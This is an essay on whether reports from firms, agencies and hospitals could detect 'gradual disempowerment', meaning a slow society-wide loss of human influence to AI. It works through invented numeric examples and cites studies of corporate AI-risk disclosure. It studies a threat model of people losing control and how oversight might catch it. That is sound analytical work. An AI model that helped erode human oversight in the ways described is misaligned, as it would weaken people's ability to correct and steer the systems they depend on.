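# Whether local reporting can detect a society-wide loss of human influence

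## Gradual disempowerment and oversight that learns from local reports

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small decisions to adopt artificial intelligence (AI), each of which seems reasonable to whoever makes it. This could happen without any machine seizing power or anyone intending the result. Human influence here means people's ability, individually or together, to change what the economy, culture and the state do.

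Experimentalist governance is a form of oversight for problems that nobody yet knows how to solve. Overseers agree broad goals with the organisations they oversee, let them pursue those goals in their own way, and ask for reports in return. They then compare the reports and revise the goals and rules based on what they learn.

Legal scholars and political scientists have written about experimentalist governance since the 1990s, mostly about its use in areas such as food safety, environmental protection and child welfare. The argument for gradual disempowerment that this discussion follows comes from a separate literature and dates from January 2025. The two ideas are connected because somebody would have to notice a loss of human influence that was spread thinly over thousands of organisations. The organisations' own reports are an obvious place to look, though it is an open question whether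 the loss would show up there.

### How people could lose influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) starts from the fact that large social systems serve people fairly well, although nothing guarantees that they will. People steer these systems explicitly by voting, choosing what to buy, striking and boycotting. They also steer them without trying to, because the systems cannot run without human labour and thought. A government that ruins its citizens loses its taxpayers and soldiers, and an ideology that wrecks the communities that hold it tends to disappear with them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues suspect that this implicit influence matters more than the explicit kind. It is also easier to overlook, since nobody has ever seen a society without it.

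The economy is the clearest example. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of gross domestic product (GDP), and payment for labour has stayed near 60% of GDP for over a century. People are therefore both the main buyers and the main suppliers, and they have money to spend mostly because they can do useful work. If AI systems took over most of that work, wages would largely disappear, and household spending would fall with them unless governments redistributed income on an unprecedented scale.

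States depend on people for taxes, for soldiers and police who can refuse an order, and for officials who apply the law with some discretion. AI could reduce all of these dependencies. The nearest precedent is the rentier state, a country whose government is funded by oil or similar income and needs comparatively little from its citizens. In an interview for CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest*, Kulveit made this comparison and said oil states tend towards authoritarian rule for this reason. The parallel is suggestive, though oil states also differ from other countries in ways besides their revenue.

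Competition drives firms to hand work over to machines. The same article gives the example of a hammer factory owner who likes her staff and has known their families for years. A rival buys robots that make hammers faster and more cheaply, customers want the cheapest hammer, and she must either replace her workers or close. Her decision is neither foolish nor malicious. Kulveit and colleagues add that firms and individuals stop investing in skills they expect machines to take over, which makes the handover more likely and eventually more necessary.

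Unlike most warnings about AI, this account does not depend on a malfunction. Kulveit and colleagues hold that people can keep losing influence while every AI system does exactly what its local instructions specify, and that losses in one sector can contribute to losses in another. Delegation, which here means letting an AI system make, or in practice settle, a decision that a person used to make, shows how this could happen. A purchasing system and a scheduling system may both work well, and people may still end up with less say over the economy that the two systems serve. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, an inspector who tested each system for faults could pass them all and miss the problem.

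"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes two degrees of loss. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off while their share of influence shrinks. For example, the economy might grow fast and households might live comfortably on dividends or a universal basic income, while labour's share of GDP falls towards zero and more and more output goes into computing infrastructure that serves no purpose people chose. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs inside a rich economy. AI-run businesses might, for instance, outbid households for land and energy until food and housing became unaffordable, even as total output rose.

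The difference affects how easily people could notice the loss. Hunger would be obvious, but people who could no longer feed themselves would have few means of changing course. Relative disempowerment leaves more room for a remedy, but prosperity would hide it. In a simplified model in the paper, inspired by simulations by the economists Korinek and Suh, wages rise through the early part of automation and then collapse before automation is complete. The model is an illustration, not a forecast, but it gives reason not to treat good wages as proof that human influence is intact.

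The argument is mostly conceptual. Kulveit and colleagues support their proposed mechanisms with economic reasoning and historical parallels, but offer no measurement showing that a society-wide decline has begun. Their argument depends on whether AI will substitute for people across nearly all cognitive work. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved on to other things. They expect AI to be different because it could take over those other things too. If people kept some large and valuable class of work, the economy and the state would still depend on them, and they would keep much of the implicit influence that this dependence gives them.

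Kulveit and colleagues argue that gradual disempowerment could lead to human extinction. We don't have to accept that conclusion to ask whether the loss of influence is detectable, because a lasting loss would be worth catching even if everyone stayed alive and comfortable. Two of their other claims bear directly on detection. They say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process, and that it may damage the ordinary means by which societies correct their mistakes.

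### The experimentalist cycle

Experimentalist governance was designed for situations in which no one has a plan. In its founding text, *A Constitution of Democratic Experimentalism*, Dorf and Sabel (1998) argued that American public affairs had become too complex, varied and volatile for a legislature or an agency to write rules that would settle most future cases. Rules general enough to last, they argued, invited self-interested interpretations. They proposed letting local actors use what they knew about their own circumstances, while regional and national bodies required them to share what they learned with others facing similar problems. Regulators would then base performance standards on information that regulated organisations supplied in exchange for the freedom to experiment. Dorf and Sabel saw parts of this arrangement already operating in nuclear plant safety, community policing,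 military procurement and child protection.

The political scientist Jonathan Zeitlin joined Sabel in applying the idea to Europe. Sabel and Zeitlin (2007), in *Learning from Difference*, traced a common pattern through European Union policy on telecommunications, medicines, food safety, employment and a dozen other fields. Sabel and Zeitlin (2011), in *Experimentalism in Transnational Governance*, set the pattern out as four linked elements, which work as a cycle:

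1. Central and local bodies, together with outside stakeholders, set provisional goals and ways of measuring progress towards them. "Good water status" is one such goal in the European Union.
2. Local units get broad discretion over how to pursue the goals. A local unit can be a firm, an agency, a hospital, a school or a sector regulator.
3. In return for that freedom, local units report regularly on their performance and take part in a peer review, which sets their results beside those of units that tried other means to the same ends.
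4. The participants periodically revise the goals, the measures and the decision-making procedures in response to the review.

No particular institution has to perform these functions. In their European work, Sabel and Zeitlin found that councils of regulators, networked agencies and looser forms of coordination all did similar jobs. A single peer review could compare methods, show where a country lacked administrative capacity and give civil society groups a chance to hold a government to account. Anyone looking for experimentalist oversight of AI should therefore ask who compares reports and who can change the goals, whatever the arrangement is called.

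The case for the cycle rests on strategic uncertainty, a condition in which people can work out an effective solution only while pursuing it. If a fixed rule is wrong, every unit makes the same mistake, and nobody has an alternative to compare it with. When units have discretion, they try different approaches that can be compared, and revision lets the next round start from the ones that did better. *Experimentalist governance* (Sabel and Zeitlin, 2012) therefore presents the approach as a response to settings where neither precise goals nor methods can be fixed beforehand. Uniform standards can also fail where conditions vary widely, because units that cannot bear the burden may comply only on paper.

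Sabel and Simon, in *Minimalism and Experimentalism in the Administrative State*, contrast experimentalism with a rival school that relies on market concepts and keeps administrative discretion small and central. Experimentalists distribute discretion widely, but unlike in ordinary decentralisation, the centre continues to measure and assess what local administrators do with it.

Sabel and the political scientist David Victor extended the argument to climate policy in a 2022 book, which Princeton University Press describes as a case for local experiment, quick learning and the global spread of whatever works. According to a summary in Diplomatic Courier's *Governance for a Healthy Economy*, firms typically have the most detailed and accurate information, so public agencies need some mix of threats and support to get them to search for solutions. This matters for AI as well. Battistoni, in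 *We Need Political Not Technological Innovation*, welcomed the general vision but was troubled that its main success story was the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. She asked why three decades of climate politics had gained so little from that example.

Her question is a useful check on the whole literature, because the idea's advocates wrote the founding texts and chose their own cases. Sabel and Zeitlin conceded in 2011 that several cross-border regimes were too young to show how well they would function. They also wrote that a regime may never start if participants see the problem too differently to agree on a first set of goals, or if one powerful player vetoes what the others propose.

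### The cycle at work in a medical centre

In one case, the cycle dealt with a problem close to the present subject, people losing control over their own work when a new technology arrives. In *Local Adaptation Without Work Intensification*, Kellogg (2022) studied the primary care department of an American medical centre she calls River for a year and a half. The technology was an electronic health records system, and the people at risk were medical assistants, who had less power than the doctors and no formal worker protections.

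Doctors welcomed the technology because they expected it to free their time for complex work while they kept control from a distance. The routines they built around it gave the assistants more work and less autonomy, which the assistants accepted at first. Kellogg treats this as a problem of collective action across several sites.

A repeated cycle of local trial and central revision changed the outcome. Individual units were free to adapt the technology to their own circumstances. A central unit with members from different groups then reviewed progress across the units integrating similar technology. Its members renegotiated which technology-related tasks each group should do, and they changed both the local routines and the technology itself. The assistants also gained allies, because the new system had given power to third parties. The assistants indirectly renegotiated their roles through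 these coalitions, and Kellogg judges that the result benefited both doctors and assistants.

River is encouraging because local decisions that suited the people making them had taken autonomy away from others, and a body that looked across the sites helped correct this. It is also an easy case, because the assistants worked inside the units under review and experienced the loss every day. A society-wide loss could fall on people who belong to no reporting unit, such as loan applicants or voters whose representatives rely on AI advice. River also had one central body that could change the software and the routines together. Extending this approach to a whole society would take much more than adding units to the review.

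### What would count as detection

Experimentalist governance is supposed to work well when nobody knows the solution in advance, as is the case with gradual disempowerment. But it corrects errors in the next round, and the loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe may become effectively irreversible before then. Any test of local reporting therefore has to consider whether reports reveal the loss early enough to correct it.

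Detection means that a real decline in the aggregate produces a recognisable signal while people can still reverse the decline. The aggregate is a quantity defined over many units or sectors together, which no single unit observes. For example, a hospital can count the decisions it has delegated to AI, but it cannot observe how much say people retain over health care as a whole, let alone over the state that funds it.

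The definition requires a real decline in human influence, so an alarm that sounded at each new adoption of AI would not qualify. Many delegations leave human influence unchanged, and some increase it by freeing people for choices that matter more to them. Kulveit and colleagues list the distinction between helpful augmentation and harmful displacement among the unsolved research questions. The signal must also be recognisable, meaning that a competent reader of the reports could tell it apart from ordinary variation.

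The decline must also still be reversible when the warning comes. Reversibility is the ability to return a delegated decision to people within a stated time and at a bearable cost. Suppose an agency needs five years to train new caseworkers, and only its present caseworkers can teach them. If an accurate warning comes two years before the last of those caseworkers retires, it is too late to train their replacements.

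Local reporting can miss a society-wide loss of human influence at three points. Welfare offices, banks and hospitals might all adopt systems that recommend decisions for staff to approve.

- Nobody records the information. The welfare office reports its speed, its costs and the fact that an official approved every decision. It keeps no count of how often officials changed a recommendation, so a slide from judgement to rubber-stamping leaves no trace.
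- Somebody records the information, but nobody combines it. All three organisations count the changes that staff make. The welfare office sends its figures to a ministry, the bank to a financial supervisor and the hospital to a health authority. Each recipient sees a small decline and has no reason to suspect a general one.
- Somebody combines the information, but nobody acts. A research institute publishes the three series side by side and the common decline is plain. No authority has the job of responding, and no bank wants to be the first to restore slower human decisions.

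The inquiry should include failures to act, even though they come after the signal has appeared, because experimentalist governance is meant to include revision as well as review, and a warning that changes nothing leaves people no better off. Margaret Mitchell, an AI researcher at the company Hugging Face, likewise told CBS News that measuring how much work passes to AI is not enough unless companies also take steps to keep people engaged in it.

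Distinguishing these failures matters because a remedy for one may do nothing for the others. For example, a new duty to keep records does not help if the figures stay in separate ministries, and a new review body can do little if nobody has collected the figures it needs.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Control requires, among other things, a working loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention, and each of these can fail, which gives a similar division of failures. A missing record is a failure of sensing. When records exist but are not combined, the failure lies between sensing and decision-making, because the people who decide never see them together. Inaction is a failure of decision-making or of intervention. The paper also lists ways sensing can go wrong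 while the sensors are still running, including bias, too little detail and indicators that lag behind events, so even a full set of reports may mislead.

They also observe that losing control at a lower level need not mean losing it higher up, which is a reason to read any such reports carefully. A hospital may hand its staff rota to an AI system while managers, doctors and voters keep the power to take it back. Its count of delegated decisions would rise, but human influence over the hospital might be no smaller than before.

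## How acceptable local reports can add up to a worsening whole

Every hospital, bank and agency can give a truthful and acceptable account of its own use of AI while people's influence over society as a whole declines. This could happen through at least four mechanisms, and detecting each one requires different information.

The worked examples illustrate the mechanisms with invented numbers, not estimates. Most use the human-decided share, the percentage of decisions in an activity that people still make themselves. This is a crude stand-in for human influence, because it counts a decision about a parking permit the same as one about a prison sentence, but it keeps the arithmetic easy to follow. In every example, the reports are honest and complete.

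### Slow accumulation

Suppose that every organisation in a country loses 3% of its human-decided share each year, and that regulators investigate any organisation that loses more than 5% in a year. Because each year's loss is 3% of what remains, after 20 years an organisation has 0.97^20, or about 54%, of its original share. People have given up nearly half of the decisions they used to make, but no organisation has lost enough in any one year to trigger an investigation.

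Peer review does little to reveal the decline, because when every office loses 3% a year, no office's loss stands out. It might even do harm, since an office that had kept more decisions in human hands could look slow and expensive beside its peers, and reviewers might press it to catch up.

Ithaca, in New York State, lost its passenger trains through a similar build-up of small choices. According to Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016), the railway was the only reliable way to reach the town in all weathers, but it was slow and uncomfortable, so people went by car, bus or plane when they could. The line earned too little to continue and closed in May 1959, to the dismay of its commuters. The economist Kahn (1966) named this pattern in *The tyranny of small decisions*. Each traveller chose how to make one trip, while the railway had to decide once, for the long term, whether to run trains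 at all. People's separate choices can thus produce an outcome that the same people would have voted against. Kahn suggested testing for this by asking residents how much they would have pledged each year in prepaid tickets to keep the service. If the pledges came to more than the fares they had paid, residents valued the trains more than ticket sales showed.

Reports on the use of AI could understate how much people want human help to remain available in the same way. A bank's customers may use its automated service for nearly everything and still want to reach a person when they fall behind on a mortgage. The bank's figures would correctly show demand for staff falling by 3% a year, but they wouldn't measure what customers would pay to keep the staff.

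Odum (1982), in *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions*, applied Kahn's idea to the coasts of Connecticut and Massachusetts, which lost almost 50% of their marshland between 1950 and 1970. Nobody planned the loss; owners and officials converted hundreds of small tracts one at a time, and no higher authority considered how much marsh to keep. At a steady rate, the loss was roughly 3.4% a year, so an alarm set at 5% a year would never have gone off. Odum thought the public would probably have chosen preservation if asked, although he cited no survey.

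Odum doubted that moving decisions to lower levels of government could solve complex environmental problems, even if it worked for simple matters such as building schools. This criticism only partly applies to experimentalist governance, which keeps a centre that reviews what local units do. But the centre has to check the total area of marsh. If it asks only whether each owner had a good reason to drain a particular tract, it can find every decision justified and still miss the overall loss.

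In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux shares the worry that delegations that each make sense on their own can add up to a loss of human influence. He therefore puts more weight on trends, such as how often people override an AI recommendation, than on any single delegation. He also expects the loss to feel like convenience or relief. If he is right, regulators can't rely on complaints to find losses that don't appear in the annual figures.

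Memory is also unreliable over such periods. In 1995 the fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly described "shifting baselines", in which each generation of scientists takes the fish stocks at the start of its career as normal and measures change from there. Fishers do the same. Older fishers had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper on their best day as young ones had on theirs, yet few of the young ones realised that large fish had ever been common. In the example above, a manager who arrived in year 15 would find people making 63% of the decisions they once made, and would have little reason to think this low. An alarm that compares each year only with the year before uses an even more recent baseline than the manager does.

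A fixed baseline exposes slow accumulation. If the regulators compared every report with year zero, they would see the loss pass a 5% limit in the second year, when it reached 5.9%. Even with a limit of, say, 20%, which would allow for considerable ordinary variation, they would detect the loss in year eight, while 78% of the original share remained. They would need only the old reports and a consistent definition of "decision".

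Keeping the definition the same is hard because participants in experimentalist governance revise their measures as they learn. If they adopt a better definition in year six and discard the old one, the baseline moves to year six, even though nobody chose to move it. They can prevent this by collecting both measures for an overlapping period and linking the two series. Overseers who begin late have a worse problem. If they first ask for reports in year ten, their baseline is already down to 74% of the original share.

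### Changing composition

In the first example, every organisation changed, but the total can also fall when none of them does. Suppose a country has two kinds of lender. People make 90% of loan decisions at branch banks and 20% at online lenders. Neither figure changes for a decade, but the branch banks' share of the country's loan decisions falls from 80% to 30%.

The human-decided share for all lending is an average of the two shares, weighted by how much each kind of lender does:

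- At the start: 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 20% = 76%
- At the end: 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 20% = 41%

Every lender truthfully reports no change, and people's share of the country's loan decisions has fallen by 35 percentage points.

This can happen even if the branch banks don't shrink, a pattern called relative disempowerment. Suppose they keep making 800,000 decisions a year while the online lenders grow from 200,000 to about 1.87 million. People then make about 1.09 million loan decisions, up from 760,000. A regulator who counted only human decisions would see a 44% rise and might conclude that people had more say than ever.

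Kulveit and colleagues give a reason to expect shifts of this sort. A person's expertise takes years to build and nobody can copy it, whereas a firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power and run it day and night. Firms built around AI can therefore grow faster, which gives investors an incentive to move money towards them. A lender that has used AI from its first day has never taken a decision away from a person, so if a regulator asked how many decisions it had transferred to AI that year, it could truthfully answer zero.

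The example is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which dividing a population into groups makes a statistical association appear, disappear or reverse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) calls the special case here Yule's association paradox, where the whole population shows an association but none of the groups does. Within each kind of lender, the year makes no difference to whether a person decides a loan application, but it makes a large difference across all lenders because applications late in the decade are much more likely to go to an online lender.

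The overall share can also fall when every local share rises. Suppose the branch banks raise their human-decided share from 90% to 92% and the online lenders raise theirs from 20% to 25%. Both can report progress, but with the same shift in activity, the overall share still falls from 76% to 45%. A similar reversal appeared in data from early in the Covid-19 pandemic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites data in which a larger proportion of cases ended in death in Italy than in China, although the proportion was larger in China in every age group. Both comparisons can be true because the two countries' cases had different mixes of ages.

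The paradox occurs only when the mix of activity changes and the groups differ in their human-decided share. If the branch banks had kept handling 80% of all decisions, the total human-decided share would have stayed at 76%. The change in mix would also not have mattered if people had made the same share of decisions at both kinds of lender. A change in mix alone could never push the total in this example below 20%, because a weighted average can't fall below its lowest component. For the total to go lower, some lender would have to delegate more, and its own reports would show that.

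Whether the total or the parts matter more depends on the question. In the encyclopedia's main example, a treatment appears useless overall because half of patients recover with or without it, but separate figures for men and women show that it helps both. A doctor who knows a patient's sex would presumably use it. For human influence, the total usually matters more because it describes the lending market that borrowers as a group face. But the total can also mislead. If the online lenders' growth consisted of tiny instalment loans for shoes and headphones, the fall to 41% would mean little, since people might still decide every mortgage and business loan in the country.

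Reporting activity volumes would reveal a change in composition. A lender that had reported only that people made 20% of its decisions would now add that it made 1.87 million decisions in all. No lender could calculate the total from its own volume, but anyone with both sets of figures could do so quickly. To judge whether the shift was important, they would also need some measure of the stakes, such as the amount of money lent.

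### Shared fallbacks

Reports can also mislead about whether people could take decisions back from AI. Suppose ten hospitals in one region have handed their bed management to AI, and the regulator asks each whether it could return the work to people. Each says it could do so within a month by hiring 60 trained people. But all ten are counting on the same pool of 200 workers, which is enough for only three hospitals.

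Each hospital has answered truthfully, because any one of them could hire the 60 people it needs. All ten together would need 600, but the pool has only 200, enough to fully staff three. A regulator who added up the answers would record ten hospitals as able to reverse their delegation, when only three could do so at the same time.

This wouldn't matter if the hospitals needed people at different times, because the pool would be free to help each one. But the hospitals may well have bought the same system from the same supplier, so a bankruptcy, a security flaw or a court ruling would send all ten to the pool in the same week. The fallback works only for isolated problems, and a society-wide loss of influence would affect many institutions at once. Banks got into similar trouble in the 2008 financial crisis, when many needed the same sources of cash at the same time.

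The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, interviewed hospital and nursing home administrators in Mississippi and Florida about the hurricanes of 2004 and 2005. Its report, *Disaster Preparedness* (2006), describes how facilities had contracts with transport companies to move their patients, but when several facilities in a community had to evacuate, they competed for the same vehicles and there were not enough. The trade publication DomPrep also complains that bus and ambulance companies often agree to provide the same service to many facilities. That may be acceptable when only one or a few have to evacuate, but the companies cannot serve them all when a disaster covers a whole region.

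Federal rules required hospitals and nursing homes to have emergency plans, and one hospital accrediting body required provisions for evacuating the entire building. The facilities were not ignoring these rules, but each check covered only one facility, so a facility could pass while relying on an ambulance that its neighbours also relied on.

The federal government did not fill the gap either. GAO found that the federal programme for evacuating patients began at an assembly point such as an airport, and supplied no ambulances or helicopters to get them there. When GAO criticised this, the Department of Defense replied that state and local governments were responsible for short journeys. A higher authority's backup plan may therefore depend on the same scarce resource as the local plans.

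The ambulance case is a good match for the hospitals in the example, except that the pool of bed managers could shrink as hospitals stopped employing them. The number of ambulances doesn't fall just because hospitals rarely evacuate. Suppose the pool of bed managers fell from 200 people to 60. Each of the ten hospitals could still truthfully report that it could hire the 60 people it needed, so all ten reports would stay the same. But the number of hospitals that could go back to human bed managers at the same time would fall from three to one.

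Regulators can detect shared fallbacks more easily when local reports name them. If ten hospitals each write "we would hire 60 people from these two agencies" instead of just "we could hire 60 people", the regulator can see that they all depend on the same agencies. The regulator would then need to find out how many people the agencies could supply. Naming other fallbacks helps in the same way, for example when a second AI supplier turns out to run on the same underlying model as the first. A joint test, in which all the hospitals requested staff from the agencies at once, would provide stronger evidence than a list of names.

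### Feedback between sectors

In the examples so far, one sector's loss did not cause another's. Suppose instead that the economy and the state affect each other, and that we can measure each one's loss of human influence in points below its starting level. Each sector has some capacity to recover. Left alone, it would carry over 0.9 of its loss from one year to the next and repair the rest. But it also takes on 0.2 of the other sector's loss:

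- Economy next year = 0.9 × economy + 0.2 × state
- State next year = 0.9 × state + 0.2 × economy

On its own, a sector would recover from a loss of 10 points, which would shrink to 9 after one year, 8.1 after two, and less than half its original size after seven. But if both sectors start with a loss of 10, each has a loss of 11 the next year, 9 from its own earlier loss and 2 from the other sector's. The losses keep growing by 10% a year, to 12.1 the year after. This growth factor, 1.1, is the leading eigenvalue of the pair of equations. The combined loss eventually grows if the leading eigenvalue is above 1, wherever the loss began, and dies away if it is below 1.

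The result is less obvious when the loss starts in one area. The table tracks a 10-point loss that starts in the economy alone.

| Year | Economy's loss, if unconnected | Economy's loss | State's loss | Combined loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 2.0 | 11.0 |
| 2 | 8.1 | 8.5 | 3.6 | 12.1 |
| 3 | 7.3 | 8.4 | 4.9 | 13.3 |
| 4 | 6.6 | 8.5 | 6.1 | 14.6 |
| 5 | 5.9 | 8.9 | 7.2 | 16.1 |
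| 6 | 5.3 | 9.4 | 8.3 | 17.7 |
| 7 | 4.8 | 10.2 | 9.3 | 19.5 |

The economy's overseers can report improvement for three years, although the combined loss grows from the first year. Their own figures start to worsen in year four, and by year seven the economy is worse off than it was at the start.

Local reports do reveal the worsening in this case, but only after the forecast has gone wrong. The economy's overseers expect their sector's loss to fall to 7.3 points by year three, as it would if nothing outside the sector interfered. When the figures worsen instead, they are likely to conclude, wrongly, that their own remedies have stopped working and to apply more of them. To stop the growth on their own, they would have to repair 40% of the economy's loss every year instead of 10%. Halving the spillover in both directions would also stop it, but they would have no reason to try that while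 they believed the problem was their own.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, culture and the state are connected in this way, with each influencing the other two. Companies lobby governments and pay for advertising. In early 2025, most of the largest social media sites belonged to companies that had invested heavily in advanced AI. Governments set school curricula and decide which contracts the courts will enforce. Culture affects how people vote, and a new stigma against an industry can leave it unable to recruit.

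Kulveit and colleagues consider the objection that these connections could also be a source of safety. States regulate markets and public opinion restrains governments, so a healthy sector might correct an unhealthy one. In the example, if outside checks reduced each sector's carryover from 0.9 to 0.7, the combined loss would shrink by 10% a year instead of growing.

They reply that the connections will carry any kind of influence, whether good or bad for people. The tobacco industry used its money for decades to shape government policy and public attitudes. A firm that profits from replacing people can likewise spend some of that profit to make replacing them easier, through lobbying or the media it owns.

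Kulveit and colleagues add that rescuing one part of society may move the problem to another. If AI took over most paid work, a government could protect household incomes by taxing AI companies and distributing the money. Economic reports would then look healthy, but citizens who once funded the state would now depend on it, which would give the state more leverage over them. A government that protected people from manipulative AI-made culture would need more power over what they could see and say. Giving voters more direct control over the state would leave it more exposed to whatever was happening to the culture. Kulveit and colleagues also point out that the incentives to adopt AI act on every sector, so the sector people were counting on for help might itself be losing human influence.

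The reply shows that sectors can worsen one another, but not that they will on balance. The tobacco case can support either side, since governments eventually restricted smoking and attitudes changed. In the example, the total grows only if the spillover is above 0.1, and Kulveit and colleagues don't estimate anything comparable. Their argument involves three sectors, however, and if each took on losses from the other two, a spillover of just over 0.05 from each would be enough for the total to grow.

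Overseers could detect the feedback from two kinds of information, the source of each loss and the gap between forecasts and results. If the state's overseers recorded that their 2-point loss in the first year came from, say, lobbying by newly automated firms, the connection would be visible while the economy still appeared to be recovering. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how far AI takes part in the channels that turn one kind of power into another, such as lobbying and financial regulation. Overseers who published their forecasts alongside the results would see a gap of 0.4 points in year two and 1.1 in year three. A single miss might be chance, but several in the same direction, in more than one sector, would suggest a cause outside each sector.

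### Losses outside every reporting unit

All of these remedies require an organisation that can file a report. But some of the decisions that people hand to AI belong to no organisation, such as when someone asks a chatbot whether to leave a job or how to vote. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI companions to take over roles that people have traditionally filled, including adviser, therapist and romantic partner. They don't regard this as obviously bad in itself, but they think it would leave people much less able to steer how their culture develops.

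Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, argue that researchers should study this behaviour directly. They use the term AI delegation only when someone adopts an AI system's recommendation or framing in a consequential decision, with little checking or thought of their own. Asking for background information doesn't count. If many people rely on the same few systems, their decisions could become more alike than their actual preferences are, even though each person consulted the system alone. Such a loss would be strictly aggregate, because no one person's choice would reveal it.

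It is unclear how common this is. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno acknowledge that most studies measure intentions, willingness or self-reported use, and few observe people relying on AI for important decisions. They also note that AI advice can help people who can't find or afford a professional, and may widen the range of options some users consider. The interactions are mostly private and unobserved, so neither the harm nor the benefit would appear in anyone's annual return.

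The nearest existing reports could even be reassuring. A counselling clinic might correctly report that human therapists conduct all of its sessions, while many people who would once have gone there talk to a chatbot at home. This is the composition problem again, but here some of the figures needed to detect it are missing. The clinic knows how many sessions it holds but can't count the people who never called. The company that runs the chatbot can count conversations, but it generally won't know what users did afterwards, or whether they would otherwise have gone to a therapist, a friend or nobody.

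## What firms and public agencies now report about their use of AI

The hospitals and lenders in the worked examples at least counted who decided what. To find a loss of human influence in real reports, a reader would want similar facts about each activity:

- the share of its decisions that people have delegated to AI;
- the override rate, which is how often people change or reject what the system recommends;
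- dependence, meaning whether the activity could continue acceptably if the AI system or its supplier were withdrawn;
- reversibility, including the time and cost involved.

The largest companies publish almost no information of this kind. Three well-known public reporting schemes, in the United States, Britain and the European Union, collect small parts of it.

### What the largest companies acknowledge

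The broadest evidence on company reporting comes from *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research group MIT FutureTech. It examined 200 of the world's largest listed companies: the top 100 by market value on 15 December 2025, and 100 drawn at random from those ranked 101 to 1,000. Its estimates for all 1,000 companies count each randomly drawn company nine times, because each one represents nine companies in that range.

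They gathered 539 documents, including an annual report from every company. The rest came mostly from searches of company websites and included sustainability reports, AI principles and corporate policies. They also emailed companies to ask for corrections and missing documents. Of the 173 companies their emails reached, 16 replied.

A language model then compared passages from these documents with a list of 24 AI risks, and a human reviewer checked the result for every company and every risk. A company counted as acknowledging a risk if it recognised that the risk existed or was relevant, even if it described no response. Even by this lenient standard, 32% of the top 100 companies acknowledged none of the risks. For the top 1,000, the estimated share is 62%, with a 95% confidence interval from 54% to 70%.

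Companies mostly acknowledged familiar problems. Among the top 100, 41% mentioned discrimination, 35% weapons and cyberattacks, and 29% fraud and scams. The listed risk closest to gradual disempowerment is "loss of human agency and autonomy", which covers people delegating key decisions to AI and AI decisions that reduce human control. Only four companies acknowledged it, all in the information sector, which includes software, telecommunications and web search.

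The estimate for the top 1,000 is 0.4%, which is those four companies divided by a thousand, since none of the 100 randomly drawn companies acknowledged the risk. With a sample this small, the true figure could be as high as about 3%. No company in either group acknowledged power centralization, the concentration of power among those who own or control advanced AI. None of the top 100 acknowledged competitive dynamics, in which developers or states race to deploy AI at the expense of safety. The estimate for the top 1,000 is 0.9%, based on one randomly drawn company weighted to represent nine.

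The passages on human agency also contain little detail. IBM wrote that AI agents could affect people's ability to think critically, make choices and act independently. Salesforce noted that an automated system might send emails that no sales manager had reviewed. Neither passage includes a number. If every company published a sentence like IBM's each year, readers would know that companies had thought about the problem, but not whether it was getting worse.

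A quarter of the top 100 acknowledged "devaluation of human creativity", but this is probably weaker evidence of concern about lost human influence than the risk's definition suggests. The definition mentions AI destabilising economic and social systems that rely on human effort, which sounds close to Kulveit and colleagues' argument about labour. However, the search terms that Saeri and colleagues used specifically for this risk mostly concerned copyright, intellectual property and rights in data. General terms such as "AI" also picked up passages, so the figure may include some wider concerns, though much of it could reflect companies' worries about ownership.

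The study measures what companies acknowledge in public, which may differ from what they know. A bank might track its override rates every week and publish none of them. Another might mention human oversight because its lawyers recommended the wording. Saeri and colleagues accept that they probably underestimated how well companies manage AI risks internally. But an unpublished figure is of little use to outsiders trying to detect a loss of human influence, unless a regulator can ask for it.

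The sample also leaves out OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, because a ranking by market value includes only listed companies. Saeri and colleagues excluded documentation for individual AI models too. The 4% figure therefore describes large listed companies in early 2026, not the AI industry. Most of these companies use AI or adapt it for particular purposes.

### Whether the companies are silent about the right things

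A company has no duty to discuss every risk, so its silence matters only if the risk is serious. To judge this, the MIT group compared the companies' documents with expert opinion from a second study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. For that study, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see the group's anonymous answers and reasons, and can then revise their own.

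Experts rated the severity of only the risks they knew well. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the following five years. They first assumed that organisations and governments would take no further AI-specific precautions. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democratic norms.

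The table sets their answers beside the company figures for the six risks that bear most directly on human influence.

| Risk | Top 100 companies acknowledging it | Estimate for top 1,000 | Experts' likelihood of severe or catastrophic harm by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive dynamics | 0% | 0.9% | 53% |
| Power centralization | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Inequality and unemployment | 3% | 3.0% | 47% |
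| Loss of consensus reality | 0% | 0% | 45% |
| Loss of human agency | 4% | 0.4% | 36% |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 6% | 1.5% | 35% |

Across all 23 risks, companies were no more likely to acknowledge those that experts thought most severe. The rank correlation between acknowledgment and severity was −0.16, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly. With so few risks, the confidence interval is wide (−0.54 to 0.28), so a modest relationship in either direction remains possible.

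The comparison is more damning for power centralization than for loss of human agency, which ranked no higher than twelfth among the 23 risks. A company could therefore ignore loss of agency and still roughly match the experts' priorities. But there are two reasons not to rely heavily on that ranking. Saeri and colleagues warn that experts may find it easier to imagine a severe security failure than a severe outcome from gradual social and economic change. Their question also covered only the period up to 2030, and a slow loss might do most of its damage later.

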